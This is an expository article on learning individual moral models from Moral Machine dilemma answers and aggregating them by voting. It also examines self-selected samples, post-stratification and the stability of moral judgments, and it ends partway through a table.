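# Individual moral models learned from few and unrepresentative answers to dilemmas

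## How models of individual people are made to vote on moral decisions

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors judge what a self-driving car should do when its brakes have failed and somebody is bound to die. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched it in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a dilemma in which the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the preferable outcome and goes on to the next dilemma.

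Awad and colleagues used such clicks to describe public opinion, but each click is also evidence about one visitor's priorities, such as how much age or obeying the signal counts and whether passengers come before pedestrians. With enough of this evidence, a program can estimate the person's priorities and predict their answer to any dilemma of the same kind, including ones nobody has posed. If researchers build such a model for every visitor, the models' predictions can be counted as votes. A car about to crash has no time to consult anyone, but its software could act on the result of such a vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind, built from the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. Whether its decisions express those people's values depends on every step from the clicks to the vote.

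A person who answers dilemmas is a respondent, and becomes a voter once a model of that person takes part in an aggregate decision. A pairwise comparison is a question in which the respondent chooses one of two outcomes. The features of an outcome are its recorded properties, such as the number of people killed or whether they crossed legally. Moral weights are numbers, one per feature, that represent how much each feature matters to a person. An individual moral model is a fitted rule, here a set of moral weights, that predicts one person's choice in any dilemma the features can describe.

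### The four steps

Noothigattu and colleagues divide the work into data collection, learning, summarisation and aggregation. During data collection, people compare pairs of outcomes. The designers had in mind a few dozen pairs per person. Learning turns each person's answers into an individual moral model, and summarisation merges all the individual models into one summary model, well before any emergency. Aggregation happens at runtime, when the car faces a particular set of outcomes. The software uses the summary model to work out how the electorate would rank those outcomes, then applies a voting rule to pick one.

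Noothigattu and colleagues merge the models because a car with failed brakes has only a split second to decide, and polling more than a million models takes far longer. They also reserve the vote for cases in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

### How answers become moral weights

To fit a model, the program first turns each outcome into a list of numbers. For the dilemma above, the list for staying on course records that the dead are pedestrians, that they crossed illegally, and that they include two elderly men and one elderly woman, for a total of three. The list for swerving records that the dead are passengers, that legality does not apply, and that they include one man, one woman and one boy, again for a total of three.

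If x is such a list of features and β is the person's list of moral weights, then β·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The features describe who dies, so most weights will be negative, and the better outcome is the one with the higher sum. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives an example of two people who both want fewer deaths, so both have negative weights on the number of lives lost. One would rather sacrifice pedestrians than passengers and has a positive weight on pedestrian deaths, while the other has the opposite priority and a negative weight on pedestrian deaths.

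People do not apply their priorities like a calculator, so the model includes some randomness. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that a person facing a choice attaches a utility to each outcome, meaning a number for how acceptable it seems at that moment, and picks the outcome with the higher number. The utility of outcome x follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean β·x and variance 1/2. The utilities of two outcomes x and z vary independently, so their difference is also normal, with mean β·(x − z) and variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The person chooses x whenever that difference comes out above zero, which gives

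P(x chosen over z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the two sums are equal, the chance is Φ(0), or 50 percent. A gap of 1 in favour of x raises it to 84 percent and a gap of 2 to about 98 percent. Close calls can go either way and lopsided ones rarely do. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work on comparative judgment in the 1920s, and the model bears the names of Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller.

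In the formula, only differences between the outcomes matter. Three people die either way in the opening dilemma, so the number of deaths cancels out and the answer gives no direct information about how much the respondent cares about it. Someone who spares the family may have done so because the family is younger, because the pedestrians were breaking the law, or because a car should protect its passengers. Distinguishing these motives requires further dilemmas in which they favor different choices.

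Setting the variance to 1/2 means that each person's weights are measured relative to that person's own inconsistency. If two people have identical priorities but one answers more consistently, their weights will have the same proportions but different sizes.

Fitting works by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the β that makes the answers the person really gave as probable as possible. If the person chose xⱼ over zⱼ in comparison j, the program maximises

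L(β) = Σⱼ log Φ(β·(xⱼ − zⱼ)).

This function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak, which makes it feasible to repeat the fit for over a million people.

A weighted sum gives each feature the same weight in every dilemma, so it cannot represent a person who thinks lawful crossing matters for adults but not for children unless someone adds a feature for that combination. Noothigattu and colleagues chose the linear form partly because it keeps the computation simple, and they note that a richer form would need new methods for both learning and summarisation.

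### One model for everyone

The summary model has the same form as an individual one. Its weights are the plain average over all N voters:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the whole mix of rankings that the individual models generate. No convenient formula exists for the weights that best match this mix, so Noothigattu and colleagues matched utilities instead. They proved that averaging the individual models' weights brings the summary model's utility for any outcome as close as possible to the mean of the voters' utilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

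The next step is a vote. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers many voting rules, which can pick different winners from the same ballots. Plurality picks the option that the most voters rank first. The Borda count gives each option points for its position in every voter's ranking (with three options, two points for first place, one for second, none for last) and picks the one with the highest total. Copeland's rule picks the option that beats the most rivals head to head. The choice of rule would seem to be a serious decision for anyone designing such a system.

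The choice of voting rule hardly matters for the summary model. Given a set of outcomes, the model generates rankings at random, and the system treats each ranking's frequency as its share of an electorate. Each outcome's utility is centred on β̄·x, with the same spread for every outcome. So if outcome a has a higher β̄·x than outcome b, any ranking that places a above b turns up at least as often as the same ranking with the two swapped. Outcome a therefore has at least as many first places as b and at least as good an average position, and it wins or ties their head-to-head contest. A voting rule could elect b and leave out a only if it favoured b by name or penalised an outcome for rising in the rankings, and the usual rules do neither. Under nearly any of them, the outcome with the highest β̄·x wins or ties. At runtime, the car's software only has to compute this sum for each outcome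 and choose the outcome with the largest.

In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extended this result to other notions of what makes one option better than another, and again found many rules that select the same winner. They think this agreement helps designers, who can cite the virtues of all these rules when they justify a decision. That seems too favorable a reading, because voting rules diverge when voters disagree in complicated ways, and averaging has already removed most of that disagreement. The rankings that enter the final vote come from one set of weights plus random noise, much as if one average person had filled in every ballot on different days.

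### A small example

Suppose the system records two features of each outcome, how many people die and whether they were crossing legally (1 if so, 0 if not). In outcome x, one pedestrian who was crossing legally dies, so x = (1, 1). In outcome z, three pedestrians who were crossing illegally die, so z = (3, 0). Three voters have the invented weights below.

| | Weight on deaths | Weight on legal crossing | β·x | β·z | Chance of choosing x |
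|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.4 | 88% |
| Voter B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 73% |
| Voter C | −0.1 | −2.6 | −2.7 | −0.3 | 1% |
| Summary model | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.5 | 42% |

For voter A the gap is −1.2 − (−2.4) = 1.2, and Φ(1.2) is about 0.88. Voters A and B would rather lose one life than three. Voter C cares almost only about the law. Each weight in the summary model is the average of its column, and z has the higher sum under this model, so the car kills the three people who crossed illegally.

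A vote among the three individual models would have gone the other way, since two of the three favour x and the average chance of a vote for x is 54 percent. Averaging the weights reverses the result because it counts the size of each voter's weights as well as the number of voters on each side, and voter C's weight on legality is large enough to outweigh the other two voters. Such a weight may reflect deep conviction or merely very regular answers, and the formula treats both cases the same.

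Such reversals are rare on the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues ran 3,000 test cases comparing the summary model's winner with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The winners matched 98.2 percent of the time when the car had two options and 95.1 percent of the time when it had ten. This is evidence that averaging the models rarely changes the winner, but not that the models are accurate, since the winners could match just as often if the individual models were wrong. The researchers used a vote of the fitted models as the benchmark because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows what the 1.3 million actual people would have chosen together.

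### The Moral Machine data and two other settings

A session on the website has 13 dilemmas. Twelve come from six themes, two from each: humans against pets, higher against lower social standing, women against men, young against old, fit against unfit, and more characters against fewer. The thirteenth is a random mixture. In all 13, the website also varies whether the car must swerve, whether passengers are at risk, and what the crossing signal shows. Awad and colleagues calculate that the themed dilemmas alone come in about 26 million distinct versions. The only possible harm is death, and it is certain. Visitors could leave partway through a session or play as many sessions as they liked.

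For the voting system, Noothigattu and colleagues recorded 22 features of each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, the legality of their crossing, and a count for each of 20 character types, from pregnant woman and male executive to dog and cat. They added the total number of characters as another feature, so each person's model has 23 weights. The dataset holds 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, or about 14 each.

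The list of features omits whether the car stays on course or swerves, so the individual models have no weight for it, even though the website varied it in every dilemma. Many moral philosophers think the difference between allowing a death and causing one matters a great deal. Awad and colleagues found a modest preference for staying on course, about 6 percentage points on average.

Much of the later evidence comes from kidney exchanges and food donation. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) had 289 online participants compare all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles, and used the resulting weights only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) helped donors,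 recipients, volunteers and staff of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food to organisations such as food pantries, build models that rank the possible recipients of each donation. Because there are so few voters and no emergency, these individual models can vote directly by Borda count, without a summary model.

### The case for letting models vote

Ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without producing a specification that an engineer could write into a program. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that moral decisions can be automated anyway, using society's aggregated opinion in place of the missing principles. They take the idea from research on fairness in machine learning, where Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had proposed using an "approximation as agreed upon by society" when the true standard is unavailable. If people later agree on some ethical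 or legal principles, designers can add them one at a time and use the vote for whatever the principles do not settle.

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues had already suggested letting models of many people's moral values vote. To the common worry that a machine trained on human judgments can at best equal human morality and will inherit its faults, they reply that the combined views of many people may be morally better than the views of any one of them, for example because individuals' "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" are "washed out in the aggregate". They add that a learning program might reveal general principles that people had followed without noticing.

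The case for aggregation depends largely on errors being idiosyncratic. If one respondent overvalues athletes and another undervalues them, the two errors can offset each other, but averaging will not remove a prejudice that most respondents share. Conitzer and colleagues claim only that the aggregate may be better. They also note that, instead of voting, a system could use the values of one chosen person or group, or only the values that everyone has in common.

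The people who built the website were more reserved about what its data could justify. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall trying to explain, as press coverage grew, that they were not saying the data should be used to train real vehicles. They also wrote with their colleagues that public preference need not be the primary arbiter of ethical policy, though policymakers who depart from it should know what the public prefers. Awad and Dsouza also co-wrote the paper on the voting system, which describes the system's implementation as a proof of concept.

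Procaccia (2026), another of the system's designers, still teaches the method at Harvard in the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, under the name "virtual democracy", with the same normal utilities, variance of 1/2 and maximum-likelihood fit. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, proposing collective decisions at every stage of building an AI system, from whether to build it to the choice of training data and objectives. They observe that a small number of people still make most of those choices.

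### Where the chain can fail

Respondents to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they may differ from the population that would live with the decisions. A person may answer the same dilemma differently on another day, in which case the model captures a passing judgment. About 14 answers per person are few for estimating 23 weights. Pooling, which uses other people's answers to improve one person's model, can fill the gaps but may also make that person look more like everyone else. An actual emergency may resemble none of the dilemmas a person judged, so the model would have to extrapolate. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual models to cancel when the system combines them, but errors that the models share would not cancel. The average weights may also match those of no actual voter, which would leave it unclear whose values the car was acting on.

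## Who answered, and what reweighting can correct

Nobody recruited the people who answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas. The press covered the launch, and the site then "went viral beyond all expectations" (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020, *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*). At the end of a session, visitors could post a summary of their choices on social networks, which probably brought in more people like them. The site launched in English and added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017.

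Moral Machine respondents are a self-selected sample, because they chose to take part. An opinion poll, by contrast, tries to draw people at random from a population. The respondents needed an internet connection, had to hear about the site, and had to be interested enough in self-driving cars or moral puzzles to keep answering. People who meet those conditions may well have different moral views from people who don't.

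### The make-up of the sample

Most of what Awad and colleagues know about these people comes from an optional survey, which they added in October 2016. It asked about age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. About a fifth of the more than 2.3 million people who had used the site (492,921) filled it in. About 70 percent of them were men. Most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties.

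The survey also missed visitors who left early, because the site offered it only after a full session. To find out whether this affected the results, Awad and colleagues estimated the same nine preferences from all the data, from each visitor's first complete session, and from the sessions of survey takers alone. Each preference had the same direction and a similar size in all three estimates, so survey takers seem to judge the dilemmas much as other visitors do. It is still an assumption that the two groups have the same mix of ages and sexes, and that the survey's figures apply to the 1.3 million visitors in the voting system.

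The number of respondents varies widely by country, from 101 to 448,125 among the 130 countries with at least 100. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France are overrepresented. A plain average over voters, such as the summary model, weights each country by its number of respondents. Awad and colleagues consider two alternatives. Counting all countries equally would give Luxembourg as much weight as India, and counting them by population would let a few very large countries dominate. They consider all three schemes defensible but open to criticism. Both alternatives also rest on the assumption that people who visited the site think like people in the same country who did not.

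### Reweighting step by step

Post-stratification is a standard way for pollsters to correct unrepresentative samples. It reweights the answers so that groups such as age bands count in proportion to their share of the population. The analyst sorts people into groups by traits that both the survey and a census record. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The analyst then averages the answers using those weights.

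In the invented example below, 1,000 people say whether a car should spare its passengers or the pedestrians. As on the Moral Machine, 70 percent of them are men and most are young.

| Group | Respondents | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Would spare the passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 40 | 560 | 56% | 25% | 0.45 | 40% |
| Men 40 and over | 140 | 14% | 25% | 1.79 | 60% |
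| Women under 40 | 240 | 24% | 25% | 1.04 | 50% |
| Women 40 and over | 60 | 6% | 25% | 4.17 | 70% |

Weighting raises the share who would spare the passengers from 47 to 55 percent, turning a minority into a majority. It also makes the estimate noisier, because a quarter of the result now depends on 60 women. The standard error, the typical size of chance error, rises from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points.

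Awad and colleagues carried out this procedure for the United States. They sorted American survey takers into 300 groups by six age bands, two genders, five income bands and five levels of education. They took each group's true share of the population from 15 million records of the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012 to 2016. The Moral Machine had respondents in 280 of the groups, and the researchers dropped the other 20, which make up less than 4 percent of the census data.

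The raw sample contained too many men and too many young people, but correcting for this changed little. The nine preferences kept their direction and their order of strength, except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which is the second weakest. The five strongest barely changed. For Americans, the main findings do not depend on this imbalance, at least if the people who visited the site are typical of their demographic groups.

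The check concerned average preferences, but designers could reweight a voting system in the same way. If wᵢ is the weight of voter i, the summary model would become

β̄ = (w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + w_Nβ_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N).

About four in five visitors never gave their age, sex or education, so reweighting would require designers to discard those people's models or guess the missing traits.

### What reweighting leaves uncorrected

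Post-stratification assumes that the respondents in a group resemble the people in that group who did not respond. Suppose that the 60 older women in the table are unusual, and that only 40 percent of older women in general would spare the passengers. The true figure for the population is then 47.5 percent. The reweighted estimate is still 55 percent, which is further from the truth than the raw 47 percent, because the correction multiplied the influence of 60 atypical people by four. The analyst could not detect this error from the data. Awad and colleagues call the assumption strong and add that a worldwide correction would mean repeating the exercise for the other 129 countries.

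Reweighting can also correct only for traits that the census records, which for the American check were age, gender, income and education. Religiosity was not among them, yet Awad and colleagues report that gender and religiosity were the personal traits with the most notable effects on Moral Machine answers. More religious respondents were more inclined to spare humans over pets and less inclined to favour people who were crossing legally. If the site attracted unusually secular people within each group, the reweighted results would still give secular people's answers too much weight.

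A group with no respondents cannot receive a weight, since its share of the sample is zero. This is a minor problem in the American check, because the 20 missing groups make up less than 4 percent of the population. Even if everybody in them disagreed with everybody else, including them could not move a percentage by more than 4 points. The age limits are a bigger problem. The researchers left out respondents over 75, although one of the questions in the check is whether cars should sacrifice the elderly to save the young.

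### How little a very large sample can be worth

It is tempting to think that 1.3 million people must be close to the truth whatever their peculiarities. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed why this is wrong in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). Let f be the fraction of the population that took part, σ the standard deviation of the opinion in the population (how widely people differ), and ρ the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. Then the gap between the sample average and the population average is

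error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

This identity holds for any sample. Let R be 1 for each person who took part and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be each person's opinion as a number. The sample average is the population mean of R·Y divided by f. Subtracting the population mean of Y leaves Cov(R, Y)/f, where Cov(R, Y) is the covariance, a measure of how much R and Y vary together. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula.

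If 1.3 million people respond out of an illustrative 5 billion adults, f = 0.00026 and the square root is about 62. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 62 × σ = 0.31σ. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which equals 0.31σ when n is about 10. With this assumed ρ, an estimate from the 1.3 million volunteers is therefore about as accurate as one from 10 people drawn at random.

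The value of ρ here is assumed, not measured. Meng estimated a correlation of about that size for support for Donald Trump in large surveys before the 2016 election, but that estimate is hard to apply to the Moral Machine. Those surveys together reached about 1 percent of eligible voters, and at that sampling fraction a ρ of 0.005 shifts the result on an evenly divided question by 2.5 percentage points. The Moral Machine reached a much smaller fraction of its population, so the same ρ implies a shift of 15.5 points. For that to happen, people who hold one opinion would have to be almost twice as likely to visit the site as people who do not. If the true shift were 2.5 points, ρ would be about 0.0008, and the sample of 1.3 million would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people, which is a respectable small poll.

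The proportion of men among respondents gives some idea of how strong the selection was. If men make up half of all adults and 70 percent of respondents, the correlation between being a man and taking part is about 0.0065, and the sample estimates the share of men about as accurately as a random sample of six people would. This suggests that a correlation of 0.005 for moral opinions is not unreasonable, though the pattern may differ because many of those opinions may have little to do with what draws people to the site.

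If a sample is unrepresentative, collecting more answers in the same way makes the bias harder to notice. Confidence intervals measure only chance error, so they narrow as the sample grows even when the estimate is wrong. Awad and colleagues had 35.2 million observations and left the intervals off their main chart because they were too narrow to matter.

An error of 15.5 points could reverse some preferences but not others. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the sizes of all nine, each as the chance of sparing one kind of character minus the chance of sparing the opposite kind. The difference is 0.51 for more lives over fewer, which corresponds to about 75 percent of choices against 25. It is 0.49 for the young over the elderly and 0.35 for people crossing legally. All three would remain majorities after an error of 15.5 points, though the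 last only narrowly. The same error could reverse the preferences for the fit (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians (0.10) and staying on course (0.06).

However, getting the majorities right is not enough for a voting system, because it also weighs features against one another. For example, it must set how many people crossing illegally count for as much as one person crossing legally. Meng's identity applies to any number attached to a person, including a moral weight, so each of the 23 average weights in the summary model has its own ρ and its own error. These errors can change the relative weights of features without changing the sign of any weight.

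### The defence of the sample

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected. Their main argument for trusting it is that the results by country make sense. Countries that differ more from the United States in culture, by a measure based on the World Values Survey (a long-running set of national opinion surveys), also tend to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. Countries with more economic inequality show a stronger preference for sparing people of high status, and countries with a stronger rule of law are less inclined to spare people who cross illegally. Careless clicking could hardly produce these patterns, and neither could a sample of people too cosmopolitan to share the attitudes of their own countries.

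The argument is good evidence about differences between countries but weak evidence about how strong a preference is within each country, which is what a car's software has to act on. Suppose that in every country, visitors to the site favor saving the larger group by 10 points more than their compatriots do. Every national average would then be 10 points too high, but the ranking of countries and every correlation would stay the same.

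They also point out that respondents' own traits made little difference. None of the six traits in the survey reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly. In a regression with all six traits together, every effect was below 0.1. This is reassuring about the strong preferences, but less so about the weak ones, some of which are also about 0.1. The survey also compared only people who visited the site. Religious people who play an online game about self-driving cars may differ less from secular players than religious people differ from secular people in the general population, and the survey could not detect this.

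The likely first buyers of self-driving cars are a poor choice of population for a vote on who should die, because the pedestrians in these dilemmas did not buy the car, and many of them are children or elderly. Another argument for the sample is that it resembles these buyers, who are internet-connected and technically minded, and that they matter most for now. That resemblance would make the sample suitable for a study of what customers will accept.

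Jesse Kirkpatrick, who works on philosophy and public policy, raised two objections in George Mason University's *When it comes to driverless cars, internet survey shouldn't influence policy*. He objected that an online survey cannot represent the many people without internet access, and that nobody knows how seriously respondents took their choices. Reweighting cannot meet the first objection, because people without access are missing from every group. The second seems less damaging, because thoughtless clicks mostly pull measured preferences towards zero. Visitors who opened the written description of a dilemma, presumably the more careful ones, also showed stronger preferences than those who looked only at the pictures.

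Kirkpatrick concluded that policy and design should not rely on the study. Awad and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they tell policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

### Results from other samples

A better test would put similar dilemmas to people whom the researchers had selected themselves. The largest follow-up has the same selection problem, because its participants were also visitors to the Moral Machine website. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death can save five. The website offered these dilemmas in a separate "Classic" mode. Of the roughly 20,000 people who filled in a survey, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were younger than 32 and 73 percent had a college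 education. They were also fairly secular, with an average of 25 on a scale from 0 (not religious) to 100.

The website's data are still useful because they can be compared with answers to the same dilemmas from better samples. In all 42 countries, respondents accepted the sacrifice most often when it meant diverting the trolley with a switch (81 percent on average). Fewer accepted it when the diverted trolley would stop only because it hit the person (72 percent), and fewer still when somebody had to push a large man off a footbridge (51 percent). An earlier survey with random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia also found more support for the sacrifice in the first case than in the second. In both the survey and the website's data, Chinese respondents were less willing than Americans to accept a sacrifice.

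The ranking of the dilemmas and the contrast between countries also appear in random samples, but the percentages may depend a good deal on who visited the site. Awad and colleagues note that acceptance of sacrifices like the one on the footbridge has risen over recent decades, to between 45 and 60 percent among people born after 1990, and that the make-up of their sample may help explain the high figure. A sample with the normal share of older people would probably give a lower one.

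The best comparison for self-driving cars is *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden, who made 12,815 decisions. A rock falls in front of a car. If the car continues, its passengers die, and if it swerves, it kills pedestrians crossing in the other lane. Each respondent saw one of three versions, with between one and five people on each side. When everyone was an adult and nobody was at fault, 78 percent of choices spared the pedestrians. The figure was 61 percent when the pedestrians were jaywalking and 89 percent when they were children crossing properly.

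In the Swedish survey, age and lawfulness affect choices in the same direction as on the Moral Machine, which supports the view that the strong preferences are not peculiar to its visitors. The preference for pedestrians is much larger than on the Moral Machine, where it amounts to about 55 percent of choices against 45. The sample may account for part of the gap, but the dilemmas also differ. In the Swedish survey, the pedestrians were always safe unless the car swerved towards them, whereas the Moral Machine varied who was spared independently of whether the car swerved. Separating the effect of the sample from that of the question would require giving both kinds of respondents the same dilemmas.

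The Swedish data also show that results depend heavily on how a preference is measured. The average respondent gave equal weight to each additional passenger and each additional pedestrian. But they also gave a large extra weight to avoiding any pedestrian deaths at all, and wanted the car to swerve and kill a single blameless adult on the road only if it carried about four or more passengers.

*Customer Preferences and Implicit Tradeoffs in Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms* (Pugnetti and Schläpfer, 2018) found that Swiss respondents also valued passengers and pedestrians about equally, even though the passengers in its 16 scenarios were the respondent and the respondent's family. Respondents valued children more than adults. Although the researchers recruited the participants, the sample was not representative. The 107 participants came from master's programmes and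 a professional services firm, more than three quarters were between 25 and 34, and most were men without children. Their agreement with the Moral Machine on children is weak evidence about the general public, because both samples are skewed in the same direction.

Paulo and colleagues also discuss an online survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. The survey reproduced some of the main Moral Machine preferences, but only when respondents had to choose one side.

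Two papers from 2026 use the original Moral Machine data to measure national values. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a single voter, with 24 moral weights fitted to the answers of visitors to the site from that country. These weights don't show how many people answered or how unusual they were.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) audits robots that run on language models, using the Moral Machine's country scores as its reference for American, Chinese, Japanese and Mexican preferences. These scores place 117 countries on a scale from 0 for the weakest preference to 1 for the strongest. For sparing the larger group, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japan's zero means that its preference was the weakest of the 117, not that its respondents were indifferent to the number of deaths. A bias that is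 the same in every country would not distort these relative scores, but one that varies could, for instance if the site attracted students in one country and office workers in another.

### Paid respondents

Many studies of moral decisions, and some of the proposed voting systems, use people who answer online surveys for money. These workers also select themselves, but someone who wants to earn a few dollars may have no interest in self-driving cars. Taking part may therefore be less closely related to opinions about the cars, which would make ρ smaller. Researchers can also set quotas for age and sex in advance. Like post-stratification, quotas balance only the traits that researchers measure, and the older people who sign up for paid online work may differ from other people their age.

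A larger sample does not correct a bias in who answers. If paid workers as a group differ from the public by 5 points on some question, a study of 300 will on average be wrong by 5 points, and so will a study of 300,000. The smaller study's margin of error, nearly 6 points, is at least wide enough to discourage anyone from taking its result as exact. Kidney allocation also raises the question of which population the sample should represent. The 289 online participants in the study by Freedman and colleagues could match the general public perfectly and still differ from the patients and donors affected by the decisions.

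## When the same person answers the same dilemma differently

Even in a perfectly representative sample, some people would have answered differently on another day. We can't tell how many from the Moral Machine's data, because the website has so many versions of its dilemmas that a visitor would almost never see the same one twice. To measure how stable moral answers are, researchers have had to bring people back and repeat the question. Most of the evidence relevant to voting systems comes from hypothetical decisions about who should get a kidney.

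### Repeated kidney decisions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients differed in decades of life gained, child dependents, drinking and past crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity.

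Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of the six were meant to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain more years of life, could work more hours, had more dependents and was less obese, and the two had waited equally long. The other three were meant to divide people. In one, the first patient had a dependent and had waited two years longer, while the second would gain ten more years of life and work twice as many hours.

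Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same dilemma is repeated. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable, and the lowest possible score is 50 percent. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on the three easy pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent on the three hard ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. In the first study, only one pair proved controversial, and stability on it was 89.7 percent.

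These scores slightly overstate how consistent people are. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average over 20 repeats, because they would usually favour one patient by luck. The samples are also small and come mainly from the United States.

### Trolley problems a week apart

The kidney studies might be unusual, since answering hundreds of similar questions could bore people and make their answers less consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, mostly in Britain, only six dilemmas like the trolley problem, then repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether somebody should carry out the sacrifice.

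Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 percent of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, with an average of 14 percent. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a scale that spans six points from end to end, and few reversals were small movements around the middle. Over half of the participants (54 percent) reversed themselves on at least one dilemma.

The 14 percent measures how often two answers disagree, while the kidney figures for response stability are based on departures from a usual answer, so the two are not directly comparable. If a person gives their usual answer with probability s, two of their answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s). A reversal rate of 14 percent therefore corresponds to a stability of about 92 percent, if we assume everyone is equally steady and ignore people who moved to or from the midpoint. This is between the stability figures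 for the easy and hard kidney pairs.

People's answers to sacrificial dilemmas seem to be about as stable over time as their answers to other moral questions. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with items from two general questionnaires about morality and found similar stability on three measures.

### Models fitted on different days

For a voting system, a changed answer matters mainly because it may change the individual moral model. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a much larger group. Of its 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs of kidney patients, now described by eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent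 of the time, and more often when more features conflicted.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and had every model predict 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the extent to which two such models agree, corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

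Suppose two models agree on 80 percent of comparisons, and each chooses the first patient half the time. Chance would produce 50 percent agreement, so model stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Two models of the same person can differ because each was fitted to too few answers, so a low score does not prove that the person's priorities have changed. Boerstler and colleagues checked for this by inventing a consistent respondent who always favoured the patient with the longer wait, broke ties by the number of dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models fitted to different sessions of this respondent agreed on 89 percent of comparisons, compared with 80 percent for real people, with neither figure corrected for chance. The fitting alone could therefore account for more than half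 of the disagreement between a real person's session models.

Boerstler and colleagues took the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But the invented respondent answers without randomness, even when the choice is close, so a real person with fixed priorities and some randomness would also score below 89 percent. The later study provides better evidence of change, because model stability declined as the time between sessions grew. Fitting errors should be as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions eight days apart, so they cannot easily explain the decline. The correlation between stability and time was only −0.12, which suggests that most people's priorities changed little in two weeks.

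Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models learned from a single person's separate sessions showed 80 percent agreement, only slightly more than the 73 percent between models of different people. This comparison understates how consistent people are. Each model in the same-person comparison used only one session, so it contained more error than the models used to compare different people, which drew on all of each person's sessions.

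Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 people at the median of each kind of stability, so "steady" in the table means steadier than the median participant.

| People | Repeated answers | Session models | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Steady | Steady | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| 49 | Steady | Shifting | Started with more features, then narrowed them down |
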